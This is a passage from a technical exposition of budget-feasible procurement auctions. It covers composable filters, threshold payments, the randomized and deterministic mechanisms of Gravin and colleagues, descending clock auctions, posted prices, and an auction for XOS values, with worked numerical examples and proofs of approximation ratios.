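Under a filter, a seller must succeed in both stages, so the smaller of the two thresholds sets the payment. The same holds if the buyer runs two truthful auctions on all the bids and takes only the sellers who win both. This does not require composability, because neither auction's participants depend on the other's result. However, the two auctions may pick entirely different winners, leaving the buyer with nothing. A filter avoids this because the second stage chooses from the sellers who survived the first.

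If the buyer instead takes every seller who wins at least one of the two auctions, a seller's overall threshold is the larger of her two thresholds. It can be higher than her threshold in the first auction because a bid too high to win there may still win the second. *Robust Analysis of Auction Equilibria* (2023) proves the corresponding result for bidders who buy, whose thresholds in several simultaneous auctions are no higher than in any one of them.

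Two auctions that run side by side, each with the full budget B, can spend 2B in total. Suppose B = 100, and one auction offers 100 to the best translator while the other offers 100 to the best illustrator. If both have costs of 10, both accept, and the buyer owes 200.

Splitting B between the two auctions before the bids arrive keeps total spending within B, even if the same sellers take part in both. A seller who wins at least one auction is paid the larger of her two thresholds. Her bid is below that threshold, so she wins the auction that sets it, and that auction run alone would pay her the same amount. One of the two budgets therefore covers each payment, so the total is at most their sum.

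If the buyer assigns each seller to one auction in advance, it can also run the auctions one after another and pass on unspent money. Suppose the translators' and illustrators' auctions each have a budget of 50, and the translators' auction spends 36. The illustrators' auction can then run with a budget of 64, provided it is truthful and budget-feasible at every budget. Sellers still have no reason to misreport their costs, because illustrators' bids don't affect the 64 and translators can't gain from the second auction.

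A bidder's own bid must not affect the share of the budget she competes for, because threshold payments could then exceed the whole budget. Suppose the buyer divides a budget of 100 between one translator and one illustrator in proportion to their bids, and hires each if her share covers her bid. With bids of 10 and 40, the shares are 20 and 80. If the other bid stayed the same, the translator's share would cover any bid of hers up to 60, and the illustrator's any bid up to 90, so the threshold payments would total 150.

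#### Giving the losers a second round

A buyer who holds a first round with half the budget and a second round for the losers with the other half can still overspend, even though each round stays within its half.

Suppose the items have equal value, the bids are 10, 20 and 30, and each round applies the equal-split rule with a budget of 50. If each round set its payments separately, the first would pay 25 each to the sellers who bid 10 and 20, and the second would pay 50 to the remaining seller, for a total of 100. But the seller who bid 10 could get 30 by bidding 26, because she would lose the first round and win the second. Over both rounds, each of the first two sellers sells at any bid below 30, and the third sells at any bid up to 50. These thresholds add up to 110.

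This chain is at least monotone, and not all chains of this kind are. Chekuri and Gamzu study bidders who want space in several containers, which the auction fills one after another. Here is their counterexample with round numbers. There are two containers of size 1 and six bidders:

| Size of the item | Bid |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (two bidders) | 1.1 each |
| 3/4 | 1.5 |
| 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 1 (two bidders) | 1.9 each |

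For each container, the auction tries two orders, highest bid first and highest bid per unit of size first, and keeps the selection with the higher total value. The first container takes the two items of size 1/2, worth 2.2 together, and the second takes those of size 3/4 and 1/4, worth 2 together. Suppose the bidder with the smallest item raises her bid to 0.6. For the first container, she is now first in the order by bid per unit of size, and only one item of size 1/2 fits beside hers. Those two items are worth 1.7 together, less than the 1.9 for a full-size item, so the auction puts a full-size item in that container. It then does the same with the second container, so she loses because she raised her bid.

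The single-container rule is monotone, and Chekuri and Gamzu identify a further condition, loser-independence, that keeps the whole sequence of rounds monotone. Under this condition, a loser who improves her bid either wins or leaves the outcome unchanged. So if a bidder who won in a later round improves her bid, she either wins earlier or reaches the same round with the same rivals, where she still wins because the rule is monotone.

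The equal-split rule is loser-independent. If the buyer refuses a seller at some position on the list, anyone who bids as much or more would also fail at that position, so removing her would not let in anyone else. This is why the example with bids of 10, 20 and 30 is monotone. But the buyer still owes 110 in that example, so loser-independence keeps such a chain truthful but does not keep its spending within the budget.

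| Arrangement | A winner's threshold | Limit on total payments |
|---|---|---|
| Composable filter, then a buying stage | the smaller of the two | the buying stage's budget |
| Both auctions read all bids, and a seller must win both | the smaller of the two | the smaller of the two budgets |
| Both auctions read all bids, and a seller must win at least one | the larger of the two | the sum of the two budgets |
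| Separate groups of sellers, fixed in advance | that of her own auction | the sum of the two budgets |
| Losers of the first auction enter the second | sometimes more than the payment in her own round | can exceed the sum (110 with two budgets of 50) |

A lottery between auctions needs none of this arithmetic, since only one of them pays.

### Checking a proposed filter

A designer who wants to put a filter in front of a budget-feasible auction can check it in this order.

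1. **List everything the buying stage receives.** Besides the names of the survivors, this may include a price, an estimate of the total value, the order of offers, or the choice of which auction to run next. Anything missing from the list will escape the other checks.
2. **Vary one survivor's bid.** Hold the other bids fixed and move hers from zero up to the point where she fails. She must pass at every bid below that point, and nothing on the list may change. A simulation can find a violation, but only a proof can rule one out. The two arguments that cover most cases are that her bid matters only to her own passing, or that the filter picks an exact optimum whose score moves equally for every set containing her.
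3. **Look for averages, totals and rankings.** If the filter computes a number from all the bids, a survivor's own bid is probably in it. The buyer can often compute the number for each seller without her bid, but then the number differs between sellers and may no longer define a single set of survivors to hand on. It is safer to compute it from sellers who cannot win.
4. **Fix the ties and the coin flips.** The same inputs must always give the same set, price and order. In the proof by Neogi and colleagues, fixing the random draws also fixes the prices for every possible set of survivors. A buyer who finds thresholds by rerunning the auction with different bids must therefore reuse the original draws.
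5. **Test the buying stage on unusual inputs.** It must be truthful and stay within B for every set the filter could hand on, including a single seller, and for every price or estimate that could come with it.
6. **Compute both thresholds for every winner and pay the smaller.** A payment of 33.33 instead of 30 in the first example would still have fitted the budget and covered every winner's bid.
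7. **Measure how much value gets through.** The lemma says nothing about value, and a filter that passes nobody meets all its conditions. If the best affordable purchase among the survivors is always worth at least 1/β of opt, and the buying stage has a ratio of α, the whole auction has a ratio of at most αβ.

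## Lowering prices until the budget fits

The proportional-share rule lowers its price per unit of value until the budget covers every seller who is still willing. Gravin and colleagues get better guarantees for additive values by stopping earlier, when the budget covers all the remaining sellers except the most valuable one. The buyer can't yet afford everyone, so the falling price only eliminates sellers, and a second stage makes posted offers to those who remain. This gives a ratio of 3 without randomness and 2 with it, down from 3.41 and 3.

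### A filter that stops early

Let r be the value that the buyer demands per unit of money. At rate r, the buyer's price for seller i is v_i/r, so all prices fall as r rises. After discarding bids above B, the buyer proceeds as follows:

1. Set r to the top seller's value divided by B, which makes her price exactly B. Drop every seller who bids more than her own price.
2. Add up the values of the remaining sellers, leaving out the most valuable one. If rB is at least this sum, stop.
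3. Otherwise raise r until rB reaches the sum or some seller's price falls to her bid. In the second case, drop that seller. Return to step 2.

If several prices reach the sellers' bids at the same moment, the buyer drops those sellers one at a time in a fixed order and repeats step 2 after each.

The four sellers are worth 40, 30, 20 and 10, their costs are 18, 20, 20 and 11, and the budget is 100. The rate r starts at 0.4. Without seller 1, the others are worth 60, so r rises until 100r = 60 and stops at 0.6. All four sellers are still in, because the first to leave would be seller 4, at r = 0.91. The prices are 66.67, 50, 33.33 and 16.67, which add up to 166.67. The proportional-share rule would have lowered the price further, from 1.67 to 1.1 per unit of value, and seller 4 would have dropped out.

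The filter is composable. While seller i remains, the buyer uses her bid only to check whether her price has reached it. The stopping test depends on the values of the remaining sellers, and the order in which the others leave depends on their own bids. If she survives and the rate stops at r, any other bid below v_i/r would therefore have led to the same rate and the same survivors. If she had bid more than v_i/r, her price would have reached her bid before the rate reached r, and she would have been dropped. Her filter threshold is therefore v_i/r. By the composition lemma, any truthful, budget-feasible auction can follow the filter, as long as each winner's payment is capped at v_i/r.

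### What the filter guarantees

The top survivor is the survivor with the highest value. Let h be her value, w the combined value of the other survivors, and C the total cost of all survivors. Three facts hold when the filter stops.

- **At the filter's prices, the buyer can afford the top survivor alone or all the others together.** The stopping test gives w ≤ rB. The rate started at the highest value divided by B and never fell, so h ≤ rB too.
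- **Hiring all the survivors at these prices would cost at least B, so rB ≤ h + w.** If the rate stopped because rB reached w, this is immediate. If it stopped because a seller left, the test had failed just before, when rB was below the value of everyone then present except the most valuable. That value is at most h + w. If the rate never moved, rB equals h.
- **The fractional optimum is at most h + w + r(B − C).** If the survivors' costs fit the budget, the fractional optimum buys all of them and spends the remaining B − C on sellers worth at most r per unit of money. If their costs don't fit, it has to leave out survivors who cost C − B in total, and these are worth at least r per unit.

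Together, the last two facts imply that the fractional optimum is at most 2(h + w), so the survivors are worth at least half of it.

The simplest second stage hires either the top survivor, worth h, or all the others, worth w in total, whichever is worth more, at the filter's prices. The winners are worth at least half of h + w, so the approximation ratio is 4. An earlier comparison of this kind made an auction overspend, but this one does not, because no survivor can change h or w without dropping out.

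Gravin and colleagues also get Chen and colleagues' approximation ratio of 3.41 this way. They hire the top survivor alone only if h is at least √2·w. Otherwise they hire the other survivors and offer her the remaining money, B − w/r.

### Offers that depend on the top survivor's answer

The ratio of 3 comes from making the top survivor an offer that depends on how valuable she is compared with the others.

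1. If h ≤ w/2, hire all the other survivors at their filter prices, v_i/r.
2. If h ≥ 2w, hire the top survivor alone at her filter price, h/r.
3. Otherwise, offer the top survivor P, the smaller of h/r and B·(2h − w)/(h + w).
   - If she accepts, offer each other survivor the smaller of v_i/r and her proportional share of the remaining money, (B − P)·v_i/w.
   - If she refuses, hire all the others at their filter prices.

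The fraction (2h − w)/(h + w) is 0 at h = w/2, 1/2 at h = w and 1 at h = 2w. The offer therefore rises from zero to the whole budget as the top survivor becomes more important.

In the example, h = 40 and w = 60. The second term of P is 100·20/100 = 20, which is below the filter price of 66.67, so the buyer offers seller 1 20. Her cost is 18, so she accepts. The buyer divides the remaining 80 among the other three sellers in proportion to value, offering them 40, 26.67 and 13.33. They all accept, and the buyer spends 100 for a value of 100. In the same market, the buyer obtained a value of 90 with the proportional-share rule alone and 40 with the deterministic auction that includes the guard against a very valuable seller.

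This result depends on seller 1's cost. If it were 21, she would refuse, and the others would receive 50, 33.33 and 16.67. The buyer would again spend 100 but get a value of 60. Seller 1's answer changes what the others receive, but no seller's answer changes her own offer, so it is always best for her to accept any offer that covers her cost.

The total stays within the budget in every case. If the top survivor accepts, the offers to the others add up to at most B − P. If the buyer hires only the others, they cost w/r, which is at most B.

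To prove the ratio, we compare the buyer's value with the fractional optimum in each case.

In Cases 1 and 2, the buyer obtains the larger of h and w. The smaller is at most half the larger, so 2(h + w) is at most three times what the buyer obtains.

**The top survivor refuses.** Her cost is at most h/r because she passed the filter, so she must have refused the other amount, P = B·(2h − w)/(h + w). Her cost is therefore above P, and so is C. The fractional optimum is then at most h + w + r(B − P). Because rB ≤ h + w, this is at most 2(h + w) − (2h − w) = 3w, and the buyer obtains w.

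Suppose the top survivor accepts, and let u be the total value of the others who also accept. Those who refuse could have covered their costs at the filter prices, so they must have refused their share of B − P. Their costs therefore total at least (B − P)(w − u)/w. Combining this lower bound on C with rB ≤ h + w and rP ≤ 2h − w shows that the fractional optimum is at most 3h + u(2 − h/w). This is less than 3(h + u), which is three times the value the buyer obtains.

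No deterministic auction can have a ratio below 3 against the fractional optimum, though a lower ratio against opt remains possible.

### Random prices that always add up to the budget

The randomized version keeps the filter and draws the top survivor's offer P at random. It divides the remaining budget among the other survivors, offering seller i (B − P)·v_i/w. The offers always add up to B, so total spending stays within the budget for every draw, no matter which sellers accept.

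The highest offer P can take is the filter price h/r. The lowest is B − w/r, which leaves exactly enough to pay the others their filter prices. Let

q = (h + w − rB) / (2·min{h, w}).

This number lies between 0 and 1/2, because rB is at least the larger of h and w and at most their sum. With probability q, the buyer draws P uniformly between the two extremes. The remaining probability goes to the extremes themselves. If h ≤ w, the low offer has probability 1/2 and the high offer 1/2 − q. If h > w, these are reversed. (If only one seller survives, w is 0 and the formula fails. She must then be the top seller with a filter price of B, so the buyer offers her B.)

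In the four-seller example, q = (100 − 60)/80 = 1/2, and P ranges from 0 to 66.67. The high offer has probability 0. So the buyer offers seller 1 nothing half the time, and otherwise draws her offer uniformly from the range of P.

| Offer to seller 1 | Probability | Sellers who accept | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 18, including 0 | 63.5% | 2, 3 and 4 | 60 |
| 18 to 34 | 12% | all four | 100 |
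| 34 to 40 | 4.5% | 1, 2 and 3 | 90 |
| 40 to 60 | 15% | 1 and 2 | 70 |
| above 60 | 5% | 1 | 40 |

The randomized auction obtains about 66.7 in expectation, less than the deterministic auction's 100, despite having the better worst-case ratio. In other markets the randomized auction does better. Suppose B = 100 and three sellers are worth 1 each, with costs of 0, 51 and 51. The filter lowers the price to 51, where both expensive sellers are about to leave. Dropping the first of them satisfies the stopping test, so the second survives. The deterministic auction offers 50 to each survivor, and only the seller with cost 0 accepts, so it obtains 1. The randomized auction nearly always offers 51 to one survivor and 49 to the other. The expensive seller receives the larger offer about half the time, so the expected value is about 1.5. The fractional optimum is 2.96.

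This market also shows why the buyer has to drop tied sellers one at a time. Dropping both would leave only the free seller, with a value of 1 for certain, and raise the ratio from 2 to 2.96.

The proof of the ratio starts with a lower bound on each survivor's chance of accepting. Let a_i = r·c_i/v_i be seller i's cost as a fraction of her filter price. Let q_i be the probability of the extreme offer that favors her, which is the high one for the top survivor and the low one for everyone else. Then she accepts with probability at least q_i + (1 − a_i)/2.

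Suppose the top survivor's cost c is above the lowest offer. She accepts the high offer, which contributes q_i. In the uniform case, her chance of accepting is (h/r − c) divided by the length of the range, (h + w − rB)/r. Multiplying by q cancels the length and leaves (h − rc)/(2·min{h, w}), which is at least (h − rc)/(2h) = (1 − a_i)/2. If her cost is below the lowest offer, she always accepts, which is enough because the bound is at most 1. The same calculation works for the other survivors, whose offers rise as hers falls.

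We multiply each bound by 2v_i and add the results. The terms with q_i sum to h + w − 2q·min{h, w}, which is rB by the definition of q. The other terms sum to h + w − rC. Twice the expected value is therefore at least h + w + r(B − C), which is an upper bound on the fractional optimum. The ratio is thus 2, and no universally truthful auction can achieve a better one, even against the weaker benchmark opt.

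The auction is universally truthful because the buyer can draw a random number before seeing any bids. Once that number is fixed, the offers depend only on the rate and the survivors' values.

### From sealed bids to falling prices

A buyer can run these auctions without collecting bids. It offers each seller i a price of v_i/r, lowers all the prices together by raising r, and lets sellers leave when they wish. When r stops rising, the buyer lowers the remaining sellers' prices to the second stage's offers. In the four-seller example, seller 1's price falls from 100 to 66.67 during the filter and then directly to 20.

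In a descending clock auction, the price offered to each seller never rises. A seller who refuses a price leaves for good, and each winner receives the last price she accepted. The buyer computes prices only from public information, including the sellers' earlier answers. *Deterministic Budget-Feasible Clock Auctions* (Balkanski, Garimidi and colleagues, 2021) confirms that both auctions of Gravin and colleagues can run this way.

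The last price a winning seller accepts is also her threshold payment, so the buyer doesn't have to calculate it separately. Until a seller refuses, her prices don't depend on her cost, because the buyer has seen only her acceptances. If the others' behavior is held fixed, she would therefore face a single sequence of prices by always accepting. She wins if and only if her cost is at most the last price in that sequence.

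When sellers' contributions overlap, lowering prices saves the buyer much of the work in the earlier sections. The buyer doesn't have to prove that the selection rule is monotone or rerun the auction to find each winner's threshold. The buyer can also safely use any method, including a fast approximate algorithm, to choose among the remaining sellers at their final prices, because the method doesn't take sellers' costs as input.

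The difficulty is deciding which prices to lower. The greedy rule can measure each seller against those already chosen, but a clock auction eliminates sellers before the buyer knows who the final winners will be.

A practical clock also moves in steps. If a step takes r past the point where the filter should stop, the deterministic auction remains truthful and within budget, but its guarantee gets worse. The randomized auction needs rB ≤ h + w to set its probabilities. If a step breaks that condition, the probability q becomes negative, so the buyer needs small steps or a fallback rule.

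### Raising the target while keeping the last success

Balkanski and colleagues solve the elimination problem by guessing how much value is attainable and raising this target, G, as long as they can meet it.

1. Give every seller a price of B. Set aside the top seller as the first provisional set, and let G be her value.
2. Double G and start a new, empty set. The sellers in the previous set wait and receive no new offers.
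3. Among the active sellers in neither set, choose the one who would add the most value to the new set, regardless of cost. If she would add m, offer her m·B/G, or her old price if that is lower. If she accepts, she joins the new set. If she refuses, she leaves for good.
4. Repeat step 3 until the new set is worth at least G. Then return to step 2, and let the sellers who were waiting receive offers again.
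5. If step 3 runs out of sellers to ask before the set reaches G, stop. The buyer chooses its winners from the last two sets.

The top seller is the fallback from the beginning, and the buyer replaces her only after finding another set worth at least twice as much, so no separate guard or lottery is needed here.

Here are the phases for five sellers worth 1 each, with costs of 10, 20, 24, 30 and 40 and a budget of 100. The buyer asks sellers with equal contributions in this order.

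| Phase | Target | Price | Answers | Provisional set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | no new offers | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 20 and 24 accept | 20, 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 25 | 10 accepts, 30 and 40 refuse | 10 |

The table names sellers by their costs. The set from phase 2 would cost 100. The set from phase 3 costs 25, which leaves 75, enough to also buy from the seller with a cost of 20 at her last price of 50. Either way the buyer gets two items, although a buyer who knew the costs could get the four cheapest for 84. Under the equal-split rule, the buyer got three items in this market for 90. The clock auction's advantage is that it also works when contributions overlap, where the equal-split rule does not apply.

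#### Why the payments fit

In a phase with target G, each seller who joins the set accepts a price of at most B/G times the value she adds. These added values sum to the value of the set, so the set's total price is at most B/G times its value. A phase continues only while the set is worth less than G, so the total price is below B before the last seller joins.

Only the last seller can push the total over the budget. When the auction stops, the buyer adds up the prices of the earlier set and, if they exceed B, removes the seller who joined it last. It offers her a lower price based on what she would add to the later set, and she can join that set instead. The buyer then chooses the more valuable of two options:

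- the earlier set, now within the budget;
- the later set, in the order its members joined, for as long as the money lasts, followed by members of the earlier set with any money left over.

The buyer checks the second option against the budget seller by seller, so neither option can cost more than B. Prices never rise, so later price cuts can't push either total above B.

#### Why the value is within a constant factor

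Let G be the final target. A seller who refused in one of the last two phases would have added at most G/B in value per unit of her cost. Sellers who refused earlier faced targets of at most G/4, so they would have added at most G/(4B) per unit. The refused sellers in the best affordable purchase cost at most B together, so these contributions total at most G. However, the buyer measured the earlier sellers' contributions against sets it later gave up, which were worth at most G/4 + G/8 + …, or G/2 in total. Together, the refused sellers in that purchase could therefore add at most 1.5G to the last two sets.

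The earlier of these two sets reached about G/2, apart from a seller who may have been removed. The buyer's choice is worth at least as much, so the refused sellers account for about three times its value and the two final sets for at most twice. This rough count gives a ratio of about 5. Balkanski and colleagues lower it to 4.75 by also counting the sellers bought with leftover money. They also give an example showing that this auction's ratio cannot be below 4.5, so a better analysis could improve the bound only slightly.

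Doubling the target is a compromise. Raising it more slowly would bring the last successful target closer to the best possible one, but it would also add phases, and in each phase the buyer loses some good sellers whose contributions overlapped with a set it later discarded.

#### Later stopping rules

The clock auction of Cui and colleagues needs no correction for the last seller. It also works when hiring more sellers can lower the buyer's value. The auction uses a target ρ and a constant β greater than 1. A seller who adds value m to a candidate set receives at most m/(β + ρ/B), where B is the budget, and the buyer keeps the difference between the set's value and its payments at or below ρ.

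The price rule gives m − βp ≥ pρ/B for each seller, where m is the seller's marginal value and p is the payment. Since β > 1, m − p is also at least pρ/B. Summing over the set shows that its value minus its payments is at least ρ/B times the payments. That difference is at most ρ, so the payments total at most the budget B.

For monotone submodular values, Han, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Triple Eagle*, improved on the ratio of 4.75 with auctions that run in linear time. *A Competitive Posted-Price Mechanism for Online Budget-Feasible Auctions* (2025) gives their ratios as 4.45 for the deterministic auction and 4.3 for the randomized one. Han and Lu (2025) reached 3.798 with a deterministic clock auction, the best ratio that Anagnostides and colleagues report. Some newer papers still list older ratios as the best. For example, *Repeated Descent* (June 2026) lists 4.45 and 4.3.

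### What a seller has to understand

With sealed bids and threshold payments, a seller has to work out why honest bidding is best and trust the buyer to calculate her payment correctly. Balkanski and colleagues point out that bidders often lie in such auctions in practice, partly because truthfulness is hard to verify.

In a clock auction, a seller only has to compare the current price with her cost. If the price covers her cost, leaving earns her nothing, and staying can't leave her worse off as long as she plans to leave once the price falls below her cost. If the price is below her cost, staying can't earn her a profit, because prices never rise. She doesn't need to know how the buyer sets prices or what the other sellers are doing.

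The economist Shengwu Li calls such auctions obviously strategyproof (strategyproof means truthful), meaning that the best outcome a seller can get by departing from the honest strategy is no better than the worst outcome of following it. According to Balkanski and colleagues, experiments show that people do follow the rules in these auctions.

Clock auctions also protect the winners' privacy. A buyer who collects sealed bids learns that seller 1's cost is 18 and could use this against her in the next round of hiring. In the clock auction, the buyer learns only that she accepted a price of 20.

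No group of sellers can coordinate so that every member gains directly. Side payments can still make collusion worthwhile, as in the example of the two advertisements.

De Keijzer, Schäfer and colleagues, in *Breaking Barriers, Finding Boundaries*, respond to sellers' limited reasoning in the opposite way, by relaxing truthfulness and requiring only that an auction not be obviously manipulable. A lie is an obvious manipulation if its best possible outcome is better than the best outcome of honesty, or if its worst possible outcome is better than the worst outcome of honesty. This gives the designer more freedom, but subtler profitable lies may remain, and sellers who find them, or hire someone to find them, will use them.

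### Posted prices when the buyer knows how costs are distributed

The simplest clock auction gives each seller a single price. Balkanski and colleagues show that, without information about costs, deterministic posted prices can fall short of the optimal value by a factor that grows like √n, even with additive values. The second stages of Gravin and colleagues' mechanisms can use posted prices because each seller who passed the filter has already shown they will accept v_i/r.

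A buyer who hires often may have that information from experience. In *Bayesian Budget Feasibility with Posted Pricing*, Balkanski and Hartline (2016) have in mind crowdsourcing platforms such as Mechanical Turk, where requesters already post prices and can estimate workers' costs from past tasks. They assume each seller's cost is drawn independently from a known distribution, which may differ between sellers.

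The buyer first solves an easier problem in which spending must stay within B only on average. It chooses a price for each seller to maximize expected value, while keeping the sum of the prices, each weighted by its chance of acceptance, at or below B. It then offers these prices as sellers arrive and deducts each payment from the budget. The buyer makes no offer to a seller whose price exceeds the money left.

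Suppose a buyer has a budget of 100 and faces a hundred workers, each worth 1 to the buyer, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 20. Each worker accepts a price of p with probability p/20, so expected spending is 5p². This equals 100 when p is 4.47, a price that 22.4 workers would accept on average. The budget covers at most 22 workers at that price, and sometimes fewer accept, so the buyer hires about 20.5 on average. If the buyer knew each worker's cost and could pay exactly that, it could hire about 31.

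The equal-split rule would hire about 22 workers here without knowing the distribution. In a market like this one, the buyer gets slightly less value with posted prices, but doesn't have to collect bids and can answer each worker on arrival.

Balkanski and Hartline bound the loss from running out of money in terms of the market size k, the number of sellers the budget can pay for at the highest price. If values are additive and the buyer chooses the order of the offers, posted prices obtain at least (1 − 1/√(2πk))·(1 − 1/k) of the benchmark, which is 79 percent at k = 10 and 95 percent at k = 100. The same bound holds for any order of arrival when sellers are interchangeable, even if their contributions overlap.

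The buyer generally loses more value when sellers' contributions overlap. Suppose two advertisements reach the same audience, worth 1, and each seller accepts with probability one half. If the buyer could coordinate the sellers so that exactly one always accepted, the value would be 1. With independent answers, the expected value is only 3/4, because sometimes both accept and sometimes neither does. With n such sellers, each accepting with probability 1/n, the loss approaches 1/e, or about 37 percent, as n grows. In large markets, posted prices therefore guarantee about 63 percent of the benchmark, or about 40 percent if the buyer computes the prices with a fast algorithm.

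These percentages are measured against the best truthful auction that knows the distributions and keeps to the budget on average, so they can't be compared directly with ratios such as 2 or 3.798. That auction also has to pay sellers more than their costs, so in the example with a hundred workers it hires 22.4 on average, not 31. Balkanski and Hartline chose this benchmark to separate what a buyer loses by using simple prices from what every truthful auction loses.

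Knowing the distributions of sellers' costs matters most when contributions overlap and sellers arrive one at a time. *A Competitive Posted-Price Mechanism for Online Budget-Feasible Auctions* identifies only two earlier kinds of posted-price auction for that case. One needs no knowledge of costs, but its guarantee worsens with the logarithm of the number of sellers. The other has a constant-factor guarantee but needs the cost distributions.

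A wrong estimate of the distributions affects the value the buyer gets, but not truthfulness or the budget. Few sellers accept if the buyer's prices are too low, and the money runs out early if they are too high.

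## Auctions for broader kinds of value

The greedy rule and the clock auctions for overlapping contributions evaluate each seller by the value she would add to the sellers already chosen. With XOS and subadditive values, that added value can grow as more sellers are chosen, so a buyer who considers sellers one at a time may miss almost all of the available value.

Suppose a workshop with a budget of 1,000 can make either one table, which needs a single part worth 2, or chairs, using parts worth 1 each from a thousand sellers. Every seller bids 1. The greedy rule buys the table part first. After that, no single chair part adds any value, so the buyer stops at a value of 2, although buying all the chair parts would have given 1,000.

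Auctions for these wider classes therefore compare whole sets of sellers. They use a composable filter to pick one promising set, then buy from sellers in that set.

### Questions the buyer must be able to answer

With n sellers there are 2^n sets, so with fifty sellers there are too many to write down a value for each. Algorithms query v instead. A value query takes a set S and returns v(S). A demand query takes a price for every item and returns a set that maximizes value minus total price, which is what the buyer would choose at those prices.

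The greedy rule needs only value queries. But Singer proved that for XOS values, an algorithm limited to value queries needs exponentially many of them to get a ratio better than √n. Bei and colleagues note that this holds even when the algorithm does not have to be truthful, so the obstacle is computational.

In one example, 10,000 items each cost 1 and the budget is 100. A hidden set H contains 100 of the items. The value of a nonempty set S is the largest of three numbers: the number of members of H in S, a tenth of the size of S, and 10. This value function is XOS, and H is worth 100.

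If the buyer asks for the value of a set chosen without knowing H, the probability that the first number exceeds the other two is below one in 20 million. When it does not exceed them, the answer does not depend on H. After a million value queries, the buyer has at most a 5 percent chance of having learned anything about H, and without knowing H it will probably buy a set of 100 items worth 10.

A single demand query at a price of 0.5 per item finds H, because H yields 100 − 50 = 50, while any set whose value comes from one of the other two numbers yields at most 9.5.

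Answering demand queries can itself be a hard problem when the value function is complicated. Matching problems are easier. For example, if each seller offers to do one particular job at one particular hour, and the buyer can use only one seller per job and one per hour, a standard matching algorithm answers demand queries quickly.

### An auction for XOS values

Bei and colleagues gave the first auction with a constant ratio for XOS values. After discarding bids above B, the buyer does the following:

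1. Put each seller into a sample with probability 1/2. Sellers in the sample cannot win.
2. Find the best affordable purchase from the sample alone, and let W be its value.
3. Set the rate t = W/(8B).
4. Among the sellers outside the sample, find the set S* that maximizes v(S) − t·c(S), where c(S) is the sum of the bids in S.
5. Find an additive function f that gives S* its true value, f(S*) = v(S*), and never overstates the value of any other set.
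6. Run the lottery for additive values, the one with a ratio of 3, on the sellers in S*, with f in place of v and the full budget B.

A fair coin, tossed beforehand, decides between these steps and hiring the top seller outright for B.

The rate t is the value the buyer demands per unit of money. It must reflect how much the market offers, but no potential winner may influence it, so the buyer sets it using a sample of half the sellers, who cannot win. These sellers have no reason to lie, since they earn nothing whatever they bid.

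Step 4 takes one demand query, with each seller's price set to t times her bid. Step 5 is possible because an XOS value function is by definition the maximum of several additive functions, and f is the one that is largest at S*. Finding f requires a third kind of query, an XOS query, which returns an additive function that is largest at a given set.

A workshop has a budget of 100. Outside the sample, two sellers offer chair parts worth 20 each and bid 10 and 30. A third offers a table part worth 38 and bids 35. The workshop can make the chairs or the table but not both, so all three parts together are worth 40. The sample's best purchase is also worth 40, so t = 40/800 = 0.05.

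| Set | Value | Sum of bids | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| both chair parts | 40 | 40 | 38 |
| the table part | 38 | 35 | 36.25 |
| all three | 40 | 75 | 36.25 |
| the cheaper chair part | 20 | 10 | 19.5 |

S* consists of the two chair sellers, and f assigns 20 to each of their parts and 0 to the table part. This effectively limits the workshop to making chairs. The values are now additive, so the additive auction applies.

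### Why no member of S* can change it

For a seller i outside the sample, with the sample and the other bids fixed, let A be the best score of any set that contains her, calculated as if she had bid 0, and let D be the best score of any set without her. Her bid affects neither number.

A bid of b takes t·b off the score of every set that contains her, so the best of these sets is the same at every bid and scores A − t·b. She belongs to S* if this exceeds D, which means that b is below

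τ_i = (A − D)/t.

At every such bid S* is the same set, provided that the buyer breaks ties in a fixed order. The function f stays the same too, as long as the buyer computes it from S* and v alone. (Several additive functions may fit, and a solver that returns any one of them could break this condition.)

Steps 1 to 5 are therefore a composable filter, and by the composition lemma each winner i receives the smaller of τ_i and her threshold in the additive auction. The additive auction's thresholds total at most B, so the payments do too. The buyer can find τ_i with two more demand queries, one with winner i's price set to zero and one with it set too high for her to be chosen.

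In the workshop, the cheaper chair seller has A = 40 − 0.05·30 = 38.5 and D = 36.25, so her limit is 2.25/0.05 = 45. The other chair seller's limit is 65. Paying both of the filter's limits would take 110, which would exceed the budget. Under the additive auction's proportional-share rule, the buyer hires both sellers, and each has a threshold of 50. The buyer pays them 45 and 50, or 95 in total.

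The lottery may instead hire only the top seller under f. The two chair sellers tie, so suppose the fixed order favors the cheaper one. The additive auction alone would pay her the whole budget of 100, but she must receive 45 here as well. If the payment were 100, a seller with a cost of 60, whose honest bid would lose to the table part, could bid 10 and make a profit of 40.

In the advertising example at t = 0.5, seller a passes alone at any bid below 5 and, unlike under the greedy rule, cannot let b in by bidding higher. The additive auction on a alone would pay her the whole budget of 24, so she receives the smaller figure, 5. (With a budget of 24, a rate of 0.5 means that the sample's best purchase reached 96 people, so this would be a very lopsided split.)

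### Where the ratio of 768 comes from

Sampling reduces the value the buyer gets, and so does using an approximate rate. To bound the loss, let O be the best affordable set, worth opt, and let k be opt divided by the value of O's most valuable member. If k is small, hiring the most valuable seller is good enough, and if k is large, sampling probably splits O's value roughly evenly.

To see this, move members of O into a pile one at a time until the pile is worth at least (k − 1)/(2k) of opt. No member is worth more than opt/k, so by subadditivity the remaining members are also worth at least (k − 1)/(2k) of opt. Sampling splits each of these two groups into two parts, and the more valuable part of each group is worth at least (k − 1)/(4k) of opt. With probability 1/2, one of these more valuable parts is in the sample and the other is among the other sellers, so both sides contain an affordable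 set worth at least (k − 1)/(4k) of opt.

The proof also uses the fact that f(X) ≥ t·c(X) for every subset X of S*. If f(X) < t·c(X) for some X, removing X from S* would raise the score. The proof then splits into two cases.

- S* costs more than B. Some subset of S* then costs between B/2 and B, and under f it is worth at least t·B/2 = W/16. Since W is at least (k − 1)/(4k) of opt, the subset is worth at least (k − 1)/(64k) of opt.
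- S* costs at most B. Its value is at least its score, which is no lower than the score of the members of O outside the sample. They are worth at least (k − 1)/(4k) of opt, and the cost term takes away at most t·B = W/8, which is at most opt/8. This leaves at least (k − 2)/(8k) of opt.

So with probability 1/2, the buyer can afford a purchase within S* that is worth at least (k − 2)/(64k) of opt under f. The additive auction secures a third of that value, and because f never overstates v, its purchase is worth at least as much under v. Steps 1 to 6 therefore obtain at least (k − 2)/(384k) of opt on average. The top seller is worth at least opt/k. A fair coin flip decides between the two, so the expected value is at least (k + 382)/(768k) of opt, which is always more than 1/768.

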